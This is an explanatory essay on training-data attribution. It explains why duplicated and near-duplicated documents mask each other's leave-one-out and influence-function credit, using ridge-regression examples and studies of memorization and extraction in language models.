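# Duplicates, redundancy and overdetermination in training-data credit

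## What does it mean to credit a training example?

Training-data attribution measures how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior. Training a language model adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word of each document a little better. Once a model has trained on billions of documents, nobody can tell by inspection which of them contributed to a given answer. An attribution method assigns each training example a number, called its credit, for how much it contributed to that answer.

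Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea of crediting a training example to linear regression, where one outlier can pull a fitted line far from the other points. Statisticians wanted to know where the line would fall without that point. Removing an example and measuring what changes works well for a lone outlier, but less well for web text, where many documents contain the same information.

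### The value function and three differences

Suppose ten documents in a large training corpus give the birthplace of Mirela Doss, an invented person, and no other document mentions her. If the trained model completes "Mirela Doss's birthplace is" with the right town, it can only have learned this from those ten documents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a similar test of attribution methods. They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on new text) on entirely fictitious knowledge, so there is no doubt about where the evidence is.

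The value function v(S) is the measured behavior of the model after training on the set of examples S. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) breaks it into three steps: choosing the data, running the learning algorithm, and measuring the resulting model. For Doss, a natural measurement is the probability the model assigns to the right town. Measuring accuracy on a thousand unrelated questions instead would give the same documents different credit.

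In a made-up example where the rest of the corpus stays fixed, v is 0.02 with none of the ten documents, 0.70 with one, 0.90 with two, and 0.95 with nine or ten.

- The marginal contribution of document i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). It depends on S. Here the first document to arrive adds 0.68, the second adds 0.20 and the tenth adds nothing.
- The leave-one-out effect is v(N) − v(N without i), where N is the full training set. It is the marginal contribution of i to everything else, and for each of the ten it equals 0.95 − 0.95 = 0.
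- The group effect of a set G is v(N) − v(N without G). For all ten documents together it is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93.

So ten documents that have no effect individually have a very large effect as a group, because the other nine make up for any one that is removed. This is called masking. Many papers use the loss, a measure of prediction error, instead of a probability. Lower loss is better, so they reverse the subtraction and take the loss without the example minus the loss with it.

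The value of v(S) depends partly on chance. The starting parameters and the order of the data are random, so two training runs on the same documents yield somewhat different models. A researcher can average v over many runs to describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a developer planning the next run. Or, as Ilyas and Engstrom propose, the researcher can fix every random choice and ask how a particular model would have turned out on different data. This suits questions about a model that already exists.

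### Retraining, the reference answer

The direct way to find a leave-one-out effect is to retrain the model without the example and compare the results. This applies to any kind of model and requires no theory of how the model works, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that several faster methods aim to approximate its result. But retraining is the reference only for the leave-one-out question. Even perfect retraining would give an effect of zero for each of the ten Doss documents, and those zeros would be correct answers to that question.

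This method is expensive because covering n examples takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each omission. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of language models with public training data, estimates that developing its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The main training mix holds 3.87 billion documents, so one such run per document would cost around ten quadrillion dollars. Studying only the ten Doss documents would still take eleven runs and cost about $30 million.

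Chance variation between runs further increases the computation needed. Estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, so halving the error takes four times as many. A single document among billions usually has a tiny effect, which even a small error can hide. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a method by Feldman and Zhang that needs less computation. It trains a number of models, each on a random 70 percent or so of the data, then compares the average behavior of the models trained on an example with that of the models trained without it. Every run therefore provides information about every example. The result is the example's average marginal contribution to random subsets, which on large data sets serves as a stand-in for the leave-one-out effect. But at the scale of Olmo 3, even a few hundred runs are out of reach for nearly everyone.

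### Influence functions and the assumption that scores add up

An influence function replaces retraining with calculus. It measures how the trained model would shift if one example's weight in training changed by a tiny amount, and then extends that rate of change in a straight line to full removal. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Let z be a training example, q the query (here the sentence about Doss), L the loss and n the number of training examples. The predicted rise in the loss on q after removing z is

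(1/n) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z) records, for each parameter, how the loss on the training example responds to a small change in that parameter. H, the Hessian, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse turns the example's pull into an actual shift of the parameters, large where the loss is flat and small where it is steeply curved. The gradient ∇L(q) converts that shift into a change in the loss on the query. A positive result means that the model would do worse without z, so z helped. (Zhu and Cangelosi score an increase in weight instead of a removal, which flips the sign.)

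The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks satisfy neither condition. Practitioners therefore replace H with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small constant to its diagonal so that it is always invertible. They also avoid constructing the full matrix, which would have 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

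For redundant data, the additivity assumption matters more. The estimate is a first-order expansion with no term for interactions between examples, so the predicted effect of removing a group is the sum of its members' scores. This assumption holds when v changes linearly from the full data to the reduced data, so that a document contributes the same amount whichever others are present. The Doss documents violate it badly. Around the full training set, v is almost flat in all ten directions, so the ten scores and their sum are near zero, while the true group effect is 0.93. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise report from earlier experiments that a set of related examples generally has a larger effect than the sum of its members' separate effects.

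Computing the influence function more accurately does not help with this. Ilyas and Engstrom computed it exactly, by differentiating through the whole training process, and tested their predictions by removing a random 1 percent of the training data. Predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. But a random 1 percent of a corpus would include all ten Doss documents only about once in 10²⁰ draws. The result supports additivity for scattered removals, but it is little evidence about what happens when a whole redundant group is removed at once.

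### Exact duplicates, near-duplicates and restatements

The ten documents need not look alike. Perhaps four websites carry the same biographical note word for word; these are exact duplicates. Three more carry it with a different headline or a few changed words, so they are near-duplicates. The remaining three, a local history, an interview and an entry in a French encyclopedia, are restatements, which give the same birthplace in different words.

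Developers try to remove copies before training because repetition can make a model worse. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), a small model that spent a tenth of its training on documents repeated around a hundred times each did no better than a model trained without repetition on two thirds of the computing power. The web data for *Olmo 3* went through three rounds of deduplication. Hashing, which gives identical texts identical fingerprints, cut 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. MinHash, a quick way to estimate how much text two documents share, reduced that to 9.8 billion. The last round deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up about 14 percent of the remaining text.

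Copies of all kinds survive deduplication. Exact copies survive partly because most pipelines compare whole documents. Pages that differ overall can still share quoted passages, templates or blocks of code, as *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) searched SlimPajama, a corpus of 627 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They found over 700,000 sequences that each occurred at least 1,000 times. More copies survive when parts of a corpus are deduplicated separately. The makers of the FineWeb corpus deduplicated each snapshot of the web on its own, and *ManufactuBERT* (2025) notes that a substantial number of duplicates remain across snapshots.

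Developers also put copies back on purpose. The pool for *Olmo 3* contained 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and the final mix contains 152 billion, so the average page went in between four and five times. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a similar step, "rehydration", which repeats documents according to how many duplicates they originally had. Even a perfect deduplication tool would not remove these copies, because developers add them after deduplication.

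Exact hashing misses near-duplicates that differ by even one character. *K2-V2* (2025), on another openly documented model, found that its exact filter had missed many pairs with only small differences in formatting or text. Fuzzy matching needs a cutoff, such as the 80 percent overlap used for SlimPajama, and pairs just under it stay in the data. Because of the scale of the data, the Olmo 3 team ran MinHash separately on 32 partitions, so near-copies in different partitions were never compared.

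Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each and found an average of about 4,000 further versions of each sequence within 14 edits. Even a filter that deletes any shared run of 50 tokens would leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. The researchers extrapolated these counts from 5 percent of the corpus and deliberately chose heavily repeated sequences, so an ordinary sentence will have far fewer near-duplicates. One of their examples is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes, almost identical except for the name and a few attributes. These articles are near-duplicates as text, but one can't replace another in answering a question about a particular commune.

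Restatements, by contrast, share information but not wording. *CuraWeb* (2026) notes that literal matching cannot detect them, and adds a stage that compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This stage also needs a similarity cutoff, and a loose one removes documents that merely share a topic. Repeated facts pose a more basic problem, because the local history and the interview may share only the content of one sentence, and no sensible rule for removing duplicate documents would drop either.

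Whether a restatement counts as redundant also depends on the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients produced by 1,000 web documents with those produced by altered or translated versions. In weaker models, the gradients from several kinds of altered version, including translations, were no more similar to the original's than those from an unrelated English document. In more capable models the gradients lined up, so training on a translation moves the parameters in much the same direction as training on the original again. The researchers also embedded 192 million documents from an already deduplicated corpus. In samples above roughly ten million documents, the similarity between each document and its closest neighbor rose faster than the trend in smaller samples had predicted. Larger models therefore train on corpora with more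 restatements, and the gradients they produce for a restatement are also closer to those for the original.

Shilov and colleagues found an apparently opposite result in a model of 1.3 billion parameters, where paraphrases strengthened the memory of a passage much less than light edits did. They allow that model size may explain part of the gap. The choice of v surely explains part of it too, because they measured memory for one exact string of words, and a paraphrase is a poor substitute for that string. If v is instead the probability the model gives to Doss's hometown, the French encyclopedia entry might raise v as much as any verbatim copy.

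### What people want credit for

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) lists dataset curation, interpretability and data valuation among the uses of attribution, and Zhu and Cangelosi add debugging and accountability. Each use requires different information about the same ten documents. If the model names the wrong town, an engineer debugging it needs to find every document that would sustain the error. Privacy depends on how much the model reveals about a particular text, and a common measure is self-influence, the effect of training on an example on the model's prediction for that same example. When a publisher demands deletion of its page, the relevant measure is how much the model would retain without it. A leave-one-out effect of zero is then correct, because the model would retain everything it had learned. Zeros are useless for dividing one payment among ten publishers who each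 expect a share, and a flat fee per document would reward whoever posts the most copies. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) considers explanation the distinctive use of attribution. Someone who asks why the model names that town wants to know which documents taught it to, even if it could have learned the same thing without any one of them.

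## Why does each copy get almost no credit on its own?

Each of the ten Doss documents got no credit because v had leveled off, so the model did as well with nine as with ten. In the simplest value function of this kind, one copy is enough. Let n documents give the birthplace, and let v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one of them and 0 otherwise.

With n = 1, removing the only document takes v from 1 to 0, so its leave-one-out effect is 1. With n = 2, removing either document leaves the other, so v stays at 1 and both leave-one-out effects are 0. The same holds for every larger n, while the group effect is always 1. Adding a second copy therefore reduces the total leave-one-out credit to 0, although the model behaves exactly as before. Testing pairs or triples does not help much either, because with ten copies, even removing nine has no effect.

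Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a version of this for a training set made up of groups whose members can stand in for one another. If the training set lacks a group entirely, the model incurs a fixed penalty ρ. A point's marginal contribution is therefore ρ if no other member of its group is present, and 0 otherwise. Once every group has at least two members, every leave-one-out effect is zero. They conclude that no fixed number can express a point's worth, because it depends on what else is in the set. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) illustrates the zero leave-one-out effects with a small neural network trained on eight points in clusters. Removing a point from a cluster of two or more did not move the decision boundary, so only the one isolated point had any leave-one-out value.

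Real groups are less uniform. In the pretrained image model features that Bai and Zhi examined, only 46 to 74 percent of the variation in the target was constant within groups, so a second member of a group can still add something.

### Ten copies in ridge regression

Ridge regression shows how much a further copy adds when the gain is small but not zero. It fits a line by minimizing the squared errors plus a penalty on large coefficients. Let all n training examples be the same point, x = 1 and y = 1, let the line be y = θx, and let the penalty have strength 1. Training picks the θ that minimizes

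n(1 − θ)² + θ²

Setting the derivative to zero gives n(1 − θ) = θ, so θ = n/(n + 1). This is also the model's prediction at x = 1, which we will use as v. The penalty has the same effect as one extra example with x = 1 and y = 0, so the prediction is the average of n ones and one zero. Welsch and Kuh (1977), in *Linear Regression Diagnostics*, also treat a ridge penalty as extra rows of data.

For n = 10 the prediction is 10/11, or 0.909. Without one copy it is 9/10, so the leave-one-out effect is 1/110, or 0.0091. Without any copies it is 0, so the group effect is 0.909. The ten single effects sum to only 0.091, a tenth of the group effect. For any n, the effect of removing one copy is

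n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n(n + 1))

Each copy's effect falls roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of copies. Doubling n cuts each copy's effect to about a quarter, so the total across all copies drops by about half.

| Copies | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.0091 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
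| 100 | 0.000099 | 0.0099 | 0.990 |

Removing the ten copies one after another lowers the prediction by 1/110, then 1/90, then 1/72, and so on up to 1/6 and finally 1/2. These drops add up to 0.909, and more than half of the total comes from the last copy. The leave-one-out effects add up to less because they count the smallest drop, 1/110, ten times.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, derive the gap for linear regression in general. Let h be a point's leverage, which measures how strongly the point's own y-value pulls the model's prediction for it. If the data contain c copies of the point, then

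(effect of removing all c) / (effect of removing one) = c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

This ratio is always larger than c when there are at least two copies. In the ridge example, h is 1/11 and the ratio is 100, consistent with dividing 0.909 by 0.0091. The ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c, where the copies alone determine the prediction. Hu and colleagues call this amplification.

Masking also depends on the strength of the penalty. With a penalty of strength k instead of 1, the single effects sum to a fraction k/(n + k − 1) of the group effect. For ten copies, that is 10 percent when k = 1 and 92 percent when k = 100, but in the second case the prediction only reaches 0.091. Masking is therefore slight when the copies together have barely changed the prediction, and it becomes severe when they have brought it close to its target. This means that single removals reveal least about facts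 the model learned thoroughly from many documents.

Near-copies also get little credit individually. Suppose two examples have y = 1 and input vectors of length 1 with an inner product of 0.9. Removing both lowers the prediction at the first one's input by 0.655. Removing only the first lowers it by 0.205, and removing only the second lowers it by 0.155, so the two effects sum to 55 percent of the group effect, compared with 50 percent for identical examples. Trained models show the same tendency. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports a self-influence of 0.495 for examples with near-duplicates and 1.410 for unique ones.

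### Do influence functions split the credit?

An influence function replaces removal with a tiny change in weight. If one of the n copies has weight w and the rest have weight 1, the prediction is (n − 1 + w)/(n + w). Its derivative at w = 1 is 1/(n + 1)². With ten copies, each gets a score of 1/121, or 0.0083, slightly below the exact effect of removing one copy, 0.0091. The ten scores sum to 0.083.

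Guu, Webson and colleagues (2023), in *Simfluence*, which proposes simulating training runs instead of scoring examples, write that influence functions evenly "split the credit" among redundant examples. As a result, they say, 100 examples that teach something essential could all rank below one example that teaches something minor but unique. Identical copies do get equal scores, because their gradients are identical, but those scores add up to much less than the group effect. If the ten copies split the group effect, each would get 0.091, eleven times its actual score. With 100 copies, an equal share would be 101 times the actual score.

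*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for linear regression that shows why. An influence score is the product of a leverage-like term and the residual, the error that remains on the example after training. In the ridge example, both equal 1/(n + 1). The copies split the leverage, and their shares add up to n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as n grows. (In ordinary regression, as Welsch and Kuh show, the leverages of all points always add up to the number of parameters.) But each share is multiplied by the residual, which also shrinks with every added copy. With 100 copies, the residual is only 1/101, so each copy gets almost no credit for reducing the error.

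Adding up the influence scores of similar documents can fail to recover the group's effect. Suppose 100 copies teach one fact and a single document teaches another, each fact with its own coefficient and a penalty of 1. Removing all 100 copies lowers the prediction for their fact by 0.990, while removing the single document lowers the prediction for its fact by 0.5. Yet the copies' influence scores sum to only 0.0098, and the single document scores 0.25, about 25 times as much. If the copies had split their credit, adding up their scores would have restored the right order. The ranking problem that Guu and colleagues describe is therefore real, and worse than their explanation implies.

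Their description fits better when the model has hardly learned the fact. With ten copies and a penalty of 100, an equal share of the group effect is 0.0091, and each copy scores 0.0083. That score is exactly 1/121, the same as with a penalty of 1, although the group effect is 0.091 instead of 0.909. Nobody could therefore tell from the scores alone whether the model barely learned the fact or learned it well.

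The 1/n² rate is specific to ridge regression, but the sum of the leave-one-out effects goes to zero whenever v depends only on the number of copies, each new copy adds no more than the one before, and v has a ceiling. Each gain between copy n/2 and copy n is at least as large as the last gain, so n/2 times the last gain cannot exceed the total rise over that stretch. Because v has a ceiling, this rise goes to zero as n grows. The sum of the leave-one-out effects is n times the last gain, so it goes to zero too. Probabilities have a ceiling of 1, and the usual losses cannot fall below 0. If v grew like the logarithm of n, without a ceiling, the single effects would sum to about 1 at any n, while the group effect would keep growing.

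The scores can be more useful on real data than this suggests. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) trained logistic regression models on five data sets and built 1,700 groups of points from each, with each group containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training data. Many of the groups shared feature values or belonged to the same cluster. The summed scores usually underestimated the actual effects, often by a lot, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.

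Groups are still ranked correctly if their scores all fall short by similar factors. In the ridge example the factor is 1 + n/k, so it would differ greatly between 100 copies and a single document. Koh and colleagues also analyze repeated copies of one point and find that the possible shortfall grows as the penalty weakens, which agrees with this factor. They show that the good correlation need not hold in general, and leave open why it held on their data.

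### Diminishing returns

The general condition behind masking is diminishing returns, which mathematicians call submodularity. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, define it as follows. For any set S contained in a larger set T, and any example i outside both,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

In words, an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. This holds in both the all-or-nothing case and the ridge example.

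It follows that the leave-one-out effects of a group's members can never sum to more than the group effect. If we remove the members one at a time, the drops in v add up to the group effect. Each drop is at least as large as that member's leave-one-out effect, because other members may already be gone, while the leave-one-out effect is measured with all of them present.

This argument also holds when there are no copies. Han and colleagues use the example of choosing sites for facilities such as hospitals. Each customer uses the best open site, and v is the sum of what all customers get. Closing a site reduces what each of its customers gets by the difference between that site and their next best one, which is zero if an equally good site is next door. Documents and questions can work in much the same way, with documents as the sites and questions as the customers. A biography of Doss might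 be one of ten documents that give her birthplace but the only one that gives her birth year. Its leave-one-out credit would then come entirely from the year.

Summing the effects of single examples can overestimate or underestimate their combined effect, depending on the training set one starts from. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that adding two near-duplicates to a training set does little more than adding one, so the sum of their separate effects is too large. This is compatible with the underestimates that Koh and colleagues found. Adding any one of the ten ridge copies to an empty training set would raise the prediction by 0.5, so the single effects sum to 5, while the true group effect is 0.909. Removing any one copy from the full set lowers the prediction by 0.0091, which gives a sum of only 0.091.

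### Examples that need each other

Sometimes returns increase instead. Suppose the model is asked which country Doss was born in. One document gives the town where she was born, another gives the town's country, and the model can answer only if it has trained on both. Removing either one takes v from 1 to 0, so the two leave-one-out effects sum to 2, although the group effect is 1. If an answer depended on ten such documents, the sum would be 10. Examples like these are complementary, and the matching property of v is supermodularity.

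Masking and complementarity can occur together. Suppose ten documents name the town and only one other gives its location. That one document has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and each of the other ten has an effect of 0, although at least one of them is just as necessary. The eleven effects sum to 1, which equals the effect of removing all eleven, even though the credit is badly distributed among them.

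Similar examples are not always redundant. For logistic regression with two classes, Heo and colleagues derive an interaction term for each pair of examples. The term is the product of the model's prediction errors on the two examples and a measure of how similar their inputs are. Two similar examples with the same label have errors of the same sign, so the term is positive and adding both brings diminishing returns. If their labels differ, the term is negative and the examples complement each other. For example, a spam classifier learns where the boundary lies better from two nearly identical emails, only one of them spam, than from either alone.

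Heo and colleagues add this term to the usual sum of influence scores. The corrected sum matched the results of retraining without a group more closely than the plain sum did on all six combinations of data set and model they tested. The correction does little against heavy masking. In the ridge example, with the squared error at x = 1 as the target, removing all ten copies raises the error by 0.992. The plain influence estimate is 0.015, and the interaction term brings it to 0.022. The correction improves the estimate of how the target responds to a change in the parameters, but it still takes that change from the first-order formula, which predicts that θ will fall by 0.083 when it actually falls by 0.909.

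The same documents can switch from complementary to redundant when another is added. If a model needs five mentions to learn a fact and the corpus has exactly five, each mention is indispensable and has a leave-one-out effect of 1. If a sixth is added, all six then have an effect of 0.

### Masking in regression diagnostics

Statisticians had already run into this problem with regression. Welsch and Kuh proposed finding influential data by deleting one row at a time and refitting the regression. They considered whether this could overlook whole groups of rows, and wrote, "There are easily constructed examples where this can happen." They suggested deleting the worst row, recomputing and repeating, but warned that this would not fully solve the problem.

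That paper was a forerunner of *Regression Diagnostics*, the 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch. Huang and colleagues cite the book and a 1986 paper by Atkinson for the masking problem, in which one outlier hides the impact of another. The early work focused on unusual points that could distort a regression unnoticed, whereas the hidden examples in a web corpus are mostly ordinary pages, hidden because they are so common. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists missed group effects among the reasons researchers increasingly question the leave-one-out effect as a target for attribution, even when it is computed exactly.

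Lawrance pointed out in 1995 that the word "masking" covered two different things, which Poon and Poon (2001), in *Conditional local influence in case‐weights linear regression*, report as joint influence and conditional influence. Joint influence concerns the effect of several examples together. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) measures it as the group effect minus the sum of the single effects, which for the ten ridge copies is 0.909 − 0.091 = 0.818. Conditional influence is the effect of one example after others are removed. Roberts, Martin and Zheng (2015) describe masking in this sense in *An Adaptive, Automatic Multiple-Case Deletion Technique for Detecting Influence in Regression*. A ridge copy has an effect of 0.0091 when the other nine are present and 0.5 when they have been removed.

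When effects are plain differences in v, the distinction between joint and conditional influence doesn't matter for two examples, because the pair's joint excess equals the amount by which removing one member raises the other's effect. The distinction does matter for three copies in the all-or-nothing case. Together they have a joint excess of 1, but removing any one of them leaves the other two with effects of 0. An analyst who deletes one suspicious example and rechecks the rest would therefore find a redundant pair but miss a redundant trio. Poon and Poon found that Cook's local influence method, which slightly changes the weights of many examples at once, detects joint influence but not conditional influence, and they built a separate measure for conditional influence.

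## How much do near-duplicates hide each other in trained models?

The ridge example has a single coefficient, so we can learn little from it about how strongly copies mask each other in a neural network. Measuring this takes many training runs, with and without particular examples. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) provides a suitable measure. It defines memorization as self-influence, which is how much training on an image raises the model's chance of labeling that image correctly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, about 32 percent of training images had an estimated self-influence of at least 0.3.

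Feldman and Zhang also looked for single training images that strongly affected a particular test image. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 were paired with only one training image. They took this as support for their theory that networks need to memorize rare examples to do well on rare cases. But masking would contribute to the same pattern, since a test image with two interchangeable sources may show no strong influence from either. We therefore can't infer from the count how many test images depend on several similar training images.

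Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) extended the measure to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. A document's counterfactual memorization is the average accuracy of models trained on it at predicting its tokens, minus the average accuracy of models not trained on it. The researchers trained 400 small models per corpus, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. In a news corpus, an all-capitals press release scored 0.65, while two stock-option reports written from the same template scored about 0.036 each. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate, the score correlated at −0.39 with the number of near-duplicates.

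Zhang and colleagues wanted repeated text to score low because they were looking for information that the model could have learned from only one document. Earlier tests had mostly turned up boilerplate and familiar phrases. A low score does not mean that the model is unlikely to reproduce the text.

### Five versions of one record

In a 2025 workshop paper, *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov, Kaissis and de Montjoye tested whether that reading is safe. They fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 1,500 question-and-answer records built from a public data set. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 were 100 originals and four near-duplicates of each, every one made by replacing one random token in the answer.

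The researchers trained 1,000 models, including each record in each model's training data with a probability of one half. To measure a record's influence on itself and on every other record, they compared the average losses of models trained with and without it, as Zhang and colleagues did with accuracies. Doing this for all 1,500 records gives a matrix of 2.25 million numbers.

They also trained a model on all 1,500 records, prompted it with the questions and compared its output with the real answers to see how much of each answer it would reproduce. They measured the overlap with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on the short word sequences that two texts share.

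| Average over records | Unique | With near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| BLEU score of the reproduced answer | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

On average, records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence of unique records, but their BLEU scores were five times as high. Someone who used average self-influence to judge which group was more at risk of leaking would therefore choose the wrong one. BLEU scores varied widely among the records with near-duplicates (standard deviation 0.313), so the model reproduced some of them poorly. Meeus and colleagues do not report whether the records with the lowest self-influence in that group were also the easiest to extract.

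A wrong answer can also get a high BLEU score. When asked where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from, the model repeated most of the reference answer word for word and scored 0.499, but it credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s instead of Lee Lantz in 1977. A model could likewise reproduce the sentence that gives a fact such as Doss's birthplace but get the town wrong.

Near-duplicates masked each other less than either toy model in the previous section predicts. If a record has four near-duplicates and each is included in training with probability one half, only one model in sixteen is trained without any of the four. If any one version were enough, the record would make a difference only in those models, and its self-influence would be 6 percent of a unique record's. The ridge formula predicts 24 percent. The measured figure was 35 percent, so the language model apparently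 kept gaining from additional versions. The comparison is rough because self-influence here is a difference in loss, which may not level off at the same rate as a ridge prediction.

These percentages depend on how much of the data each model sees. Averaging an example's effect over training sets chosen by coin flips estimates its Banzhaf value, which is generally larger than the leave-one-out effect when returns diminish. For the model trained on all five versions, removing one would therefore probably have an effect smaller than 0.495. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a random quarter of the data, and at that rate 32 percent of models would lack all four near-duplicates. With the 70 percent samples that Feldman and Zhang used, fewer than 1 percent would. The same corpus can therefore show mild or severe masking depending on the sampling rate, so self-influence scores from different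 papers are not directly comparable.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers fine-tuned a small model for three passes over a tiny data set, in which one group of five made up a third of a percent of the records. Few groups of web pages come close to that share of a pretraining corpus. The near-duplicates were also artificial. They differed by a random token in the middle of an answer, which is not how most web pages differ.

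### Repetition makes text easier to extract

Other researchers had already shown that models reproduce repeated text more often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, generated text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and searched it for passages from the training data. The models generated a sequence that occurred ten times in training about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would generate it only ten times as often. They also compared a model trained on a corpus with one trained on the same corpus after repeated passages were removed, and the second generated about 20 times less training text.

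This steep rise means that copies do not always mask each other. Suppose the rate at which a model reproduces a particular sequence grows with the cube of the number of copies, which would match a thousandfold rise from one copy to ten. Removing one of the ten then cuts the rate by 27 percent, and the ten leave-one-out effects sum to 2.7 times the group effect. If v is the rate of verbatim reproduction, the copies are complementary, at least until the rate approaches its ceiling. Kandpal and colleagues compared different sequences with different counts, so the cube is only a guess about how the rate would change for any one sequence.

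Their comparison also leaves open whether repetition itself is the cause, since text that websites copy often may be easier to learn anyway. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, addressed this problem by choosing the number of copies at random. They pretrained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times. Memorization rose with the number of copies. The larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a text, and at the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorized nearly every text less strongly. With 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the person's details could almost always get the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus to supply a missing one.

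The same experiment also shows that the measured effect of duplicates depends on the choice of v. For Wikipedia passages in that model, four copies measurably lowered the loss, but verbatim reproduction showed no clear change until there were 16. A test for exact reproduction would therefore miss the effect of the early copies. Self-influence based on loss and a count of extracted passages can rank the same documents differently, even without masking.

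The link between repetition and extraction also holds in recent fine-tuning experiments. Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned models from three families on a million sequences at a time. For chat logs, a classifier given only how compressible a sequence was and how often it occurred could predict whether the model would reproduce it, with an AUC of about 0.95. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random reproduced sequence above a random one that was not reproduced, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The share of sequences memorized also grew by roughly 30 to 80 percent with each doubling of model size, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

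There is good evidence at larger scale that repeated records are easier to extract. The other half of the 2025 result, that their self-influence is low, has been tested less. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Borkar and colleagues measured self-influence, and nobody appears to have computed the full influence matrix for a larger model, which would take hundreds of training runs.

### How much does an edited copy count?

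Meeus and colleagues changed a single token per near-duplicate because earlier work by three of them had found that such copies reinforce each other strongly. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted synthetic sequences of 100 tokens into 100 books, fine-tuned a model on the books, and tested how well its loss separated these sequences from similar ones it had never seen. The AUC was 0.59 for sequences inserted once and 0.90 for those inserted ten times without changes. Replacing four tokens in nine of the ten copies lowered the AUC only to 0.87. Replacing about a third of the tokens in those nine lowered it to 0.68, still well above the figure for a single copy.

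In their 2026 paper, Shilov and colleagues measured how many exact copies would have the same effect as one near-duplicate. Across four models, a near-duplicate with 10 percent of its tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with half replaced to 0.13 to 0.19. Paraphrases ranged from 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that shared more wording with the original.

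One-token edits are therefore close to exact copies, so the drop in self-influence from 1.410 to 0.495 is probably near the largest that five versions of a text can cause in each other. Web pages that differ more should mask each other less, as long as v measures memory for exact wording.

### Classifiers and language models

The closest later test of masking itself is *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behavior whether a given record was in its training data. Liu and colleagues varied the presence of the exact record separately from the presence of its near-duplicates, to check how much of the record's own trace remains when its near-duplicates are already in the data.

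Near-duplicates made individual training images much harder to detect in image classifiers. On a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), the detection score for a set of easily detected images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, fell from 0.55 to 0.11 when the training data included eight near-duplicates of each image. The effect was smaller in a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on news articles. The AUC for detecting the exact article, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 without near-duplicates and 0.75 with them.

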